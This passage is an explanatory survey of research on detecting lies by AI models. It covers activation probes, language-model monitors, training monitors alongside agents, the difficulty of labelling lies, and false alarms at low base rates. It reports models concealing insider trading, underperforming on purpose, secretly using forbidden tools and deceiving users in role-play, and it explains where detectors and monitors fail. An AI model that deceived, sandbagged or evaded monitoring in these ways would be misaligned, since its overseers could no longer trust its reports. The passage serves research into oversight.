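The detector's scores closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its *next* answers. The detector could therefore flag a model that had instructions to lie but hadn't yet done so, and miss one that had lied once but would be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's right answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave them a low probability of being lies. So it is a better guide to how the source is behaving now than to whether a particular statement is a lie.

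### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model calculates thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or part of a word it processes. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each activation from one stage of this calculation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the model is being deceptive.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues trained such a probe on simple statements about the world. They gave a model each statement twice, telling it once to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement was the same both times, the probe had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. It then achieved an AUC above 0.96 on much more complicated tests, in which models hid insider trading or underperformed on purpose. But it sometimes flagged completely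 honest answers.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach with a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. They also trained probes with other pairs of instructions, including 16 pairs that each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or white lies. The table compares the original pair with the best of these targeted pairs on five of the ten sets.

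| What the model did in the deceptive answers | AUC with the original pair | AUC with the best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to convince a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Wrote disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeated a lie about a well-known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperformed on a test of its abilities | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lied about a well-known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
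| Average over all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best targeted probe for each set after seeing the results. The best single probe they could have chosen in advance averaged 0.721. They also created test sets for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the original for 12 of them. A checker who knows which kind of deception to expect can therefore do somewhat better, but often she won't know.

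Probes trained and tested on answers from the same set had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. This may mean that the activations contain clear signs of each kind of deception and that these signs differ from one kind to another. The probes may also have learned quirks of each set that are unrelated to deception.

Their examples of false alarms suggest that the original probe was detecting something broader than deception. It flagged harmless fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag a truthful answer when the model is playing a role that calls for a lie.

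### Reading the conversation

A monitor can also be a second language model that reads the conversation and gives a verdict or a score. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers in 12 settings. The largest model they tested as a detector, Qwen3-235B, had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied.

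Some of the examples were easy because the model's instructions openly told it to lie, and a monitor that saw the whole conversation could read those instructions. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, had more trouble, so Hopkins and colleagues trained it on half the kinds of lie. Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking it without training. It seems to have learned what particular lies look like, since training on one kind of claimed inability helped it recognise another kind, but training on other lies didn't help it recognise deliberate underperformance.

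Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. If the reasoning includes a plan to mislead the user, that is fairly clear evidence of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the most sophisticated deception known at the time still depended on written reasoning. But they cite evidence that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and they warn that more capable models may need it less.

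### Training the monitor and the agent together

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that take many steps to complete a task. People usually judge such an agent by its final result, so it can gain by breaking rules along the way and not mentioning it. Li and colleagues trained a monitor to read the complete record of the agent's actions. The monitor had to name the deceptive behaviour, quote the evidence and explain the connection between them.

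A third model, the verifier, didn't change during training. It checked that the quoted passages really appeared in the record and that they supported the accusation, then gave the monitor's report a score V. In the idealised version,

- V = c if the report correctly exposes deception,
- V = 0 if it correctly finds none,
- V = −c if it is wrong.

The monitor's reward was V. The agent's reward was its score for the final result minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, only positive values of V counted against the agent, so the agent didn't get a bonus when the verifier rejected a false accusation.

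They tested this in three settings. In role-play, a user asked the agent about its hidden motive or about a mistake that only the agent knew it had made. In a question-answering task, the agent could use a forbidden tool that supplied the right answers, and in a shopping task, it could use two restricted tools. The table gives the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B.

| Training method | Deceptive in role-play | Right answers without the forbidden tool | Successful purchases without the restricted tools |
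|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for results only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewards for results plus general safety training | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Agent that monitors itself | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Monitor that cites evidence, untrained | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor that cites evidence, trained | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

Across three agents, the trained monitor reduced deception in role-play by an average of 26 percentage points compared with the best alternative for each agent. Most of this reduction came from Gemma 3 4B, where the rate fell from 60.4% to 6.3%. The reductions for the other two agents were 13 and 11 points. A monitor much smaller than the agent worked about as well, although it usually needed more training.

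GPT-5.6 Sol graded the role-play answers and classified between 6% and 9% of them as still deceptive. It had disagreed with human graders on 6.7% of 480 samples, so its mistakes could be as common as the remaining deception.

Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the agent's best strategy if the monitor plays its best strategy, the penalty is large enough, and the verifier's average score for any report is never off by more than c/2. They estimate the error at 0.18c for their main verifier and 0.49c for the weakest they tried. However, they calculated these figures from average error rates, while the theorem depends on the worst case. A verifier with a low average error can still be wrong every time about one kind of record.

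The shopping and question-answering tasks also test something easier than detecting a hidden belief. The record shows whether the agent used a forbidden tool, and the monitor only has to find and report it. This helps when nobody has time to read the record, but a monitor that must quote its evidence can't report a lie that leaves no trace in the record.

Training with a poor lie detector can also make a model more deceptive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) reports that training with an accurate detector made models overwhelmingly honest, while training with a poor one made more than 80% of responses deceptive.

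### Knowing which examples are lies

To test a detector, researchers need examples they know are lies. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so researchers must know what the model believes as well as what is true. They usually ask a question neutrally, ask it again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and count the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first. Hopkins and colleagues did this and then had GPT-5 review the examples with all the available information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels.

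Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly interested in *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why a contradiction may not be strategic deception.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. A researcher could test this by checking whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to mislead her.

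The model may also think it is writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues showed it such scenarios and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model thinks it is writing fiction, its false statements are no more lies than an actor's lines on stage, and a lie detector that doesn't flag them may be right.

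Finally, the scenario may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. When Gemini was playing the MASK characters, by contrast, it almost always returned to its real identity once the researchers told it to stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, so they doubt that it was merely following instructions. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so.

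Researchers have only partial solutions to these problems. They can label an answer as deceptive when the model's written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive, but this test can't show whether a detector would catch deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal. They can train a model to hold a false belief and then to lie about it, but they still have to confirm that it holds the belief. They can also look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not the statement is meant to deceive. This makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still need to know what the model believes.

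Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because actions can be better evidence than words. If an agent tells a user that it has backed up her files, but then avoids every step that would be safe only with a backup, that is evidence that it doesn't believe its own statement. They don't think the labelling problem is insurmountable. They object that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception, though one may already work well.

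The easiest lies to label are also the ones a checker could expose without a detector. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, which looks back on a contest between lie detectors, notes that most of the lies concerned facts that a judge could check. It is unclear how a judge weaker than the model could label lies about, for example, how to weigh conflicting evidence. High scores on checkable facts are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a detector works when the facts cannot be checked. The reporter in the vault example had the same problem, since people could label only the cases they understood.

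### Why most alarms can be false

Even with perfect labels, a detector's score in a test can give a misleading idea of how useful it will be. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements, and one statement in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 statements, the average results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest statements | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
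| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

When the alarm goes off, the chance that the statement is a lie is

95 ÷ 1,094 ≈ 9%.

In a test where half the statements were lies, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. If only one statement in 1,000 were a lie, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 honest statements for half of its alarms to be right.

The detector can still save a lot of work. If the checker can investigate every flagged statement, she finds 95 of the 100 lies after 1,094 investigations, compared with about 95,000 if she picked statements at random. But if she can't check the facts, she is left with 1,094 flagged statements and can't tell which 95 are lies. Running the detector again helps only if its false alarms are random. The probe that flagged the truthful answer about Boeing would flag it every time, because the same text and instructions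 produce the same activations.

Counting alarms doesn't reliably reveal which sources are deceptive either. Over 1,000 statements, an honest source sets off ten false alarms on average, and a source that lies once sets off 10.94, a difference far too small to notice. A source that lies in a tenth of its statements would set off about 104 alarms and be easy to spot, so the method works best on sources that lie often.

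### Sincere mistakes and misleading truths

Even a perfect lie detector would leave some errors. In the earlier yes-or-no example, an honest source was right 95% of the time and a deceptive one gave the opposite answer. With a perfect detector, the checker could believe every sincere answer and reverse every lie, and she would be right 95% of the time, however likely the source was to be deceptive. She would be wrong the other 5% of the time because the source itself was wrong, and a lie detector isn't designed to catch sincere mistakes. If she could be right 97% of the time working alone, she would do better without the source.

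A source can also mislead without lying. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. The company that published only its three successful drug trials could pass a lie detector test on every figure it published.

Some probes look for an intention to mislead instead of a false statement, so they might catch this. Natarajan and colleagues trained an evasion probe that had an AUC of 0.999 on answers from a model they had told to be evasive or direct. It is less clear how well the probe would work on a model that was evasive without being told to be. Even from a correct alarm, the organiser would learn only that her source was hiding something, not what it was hiding.
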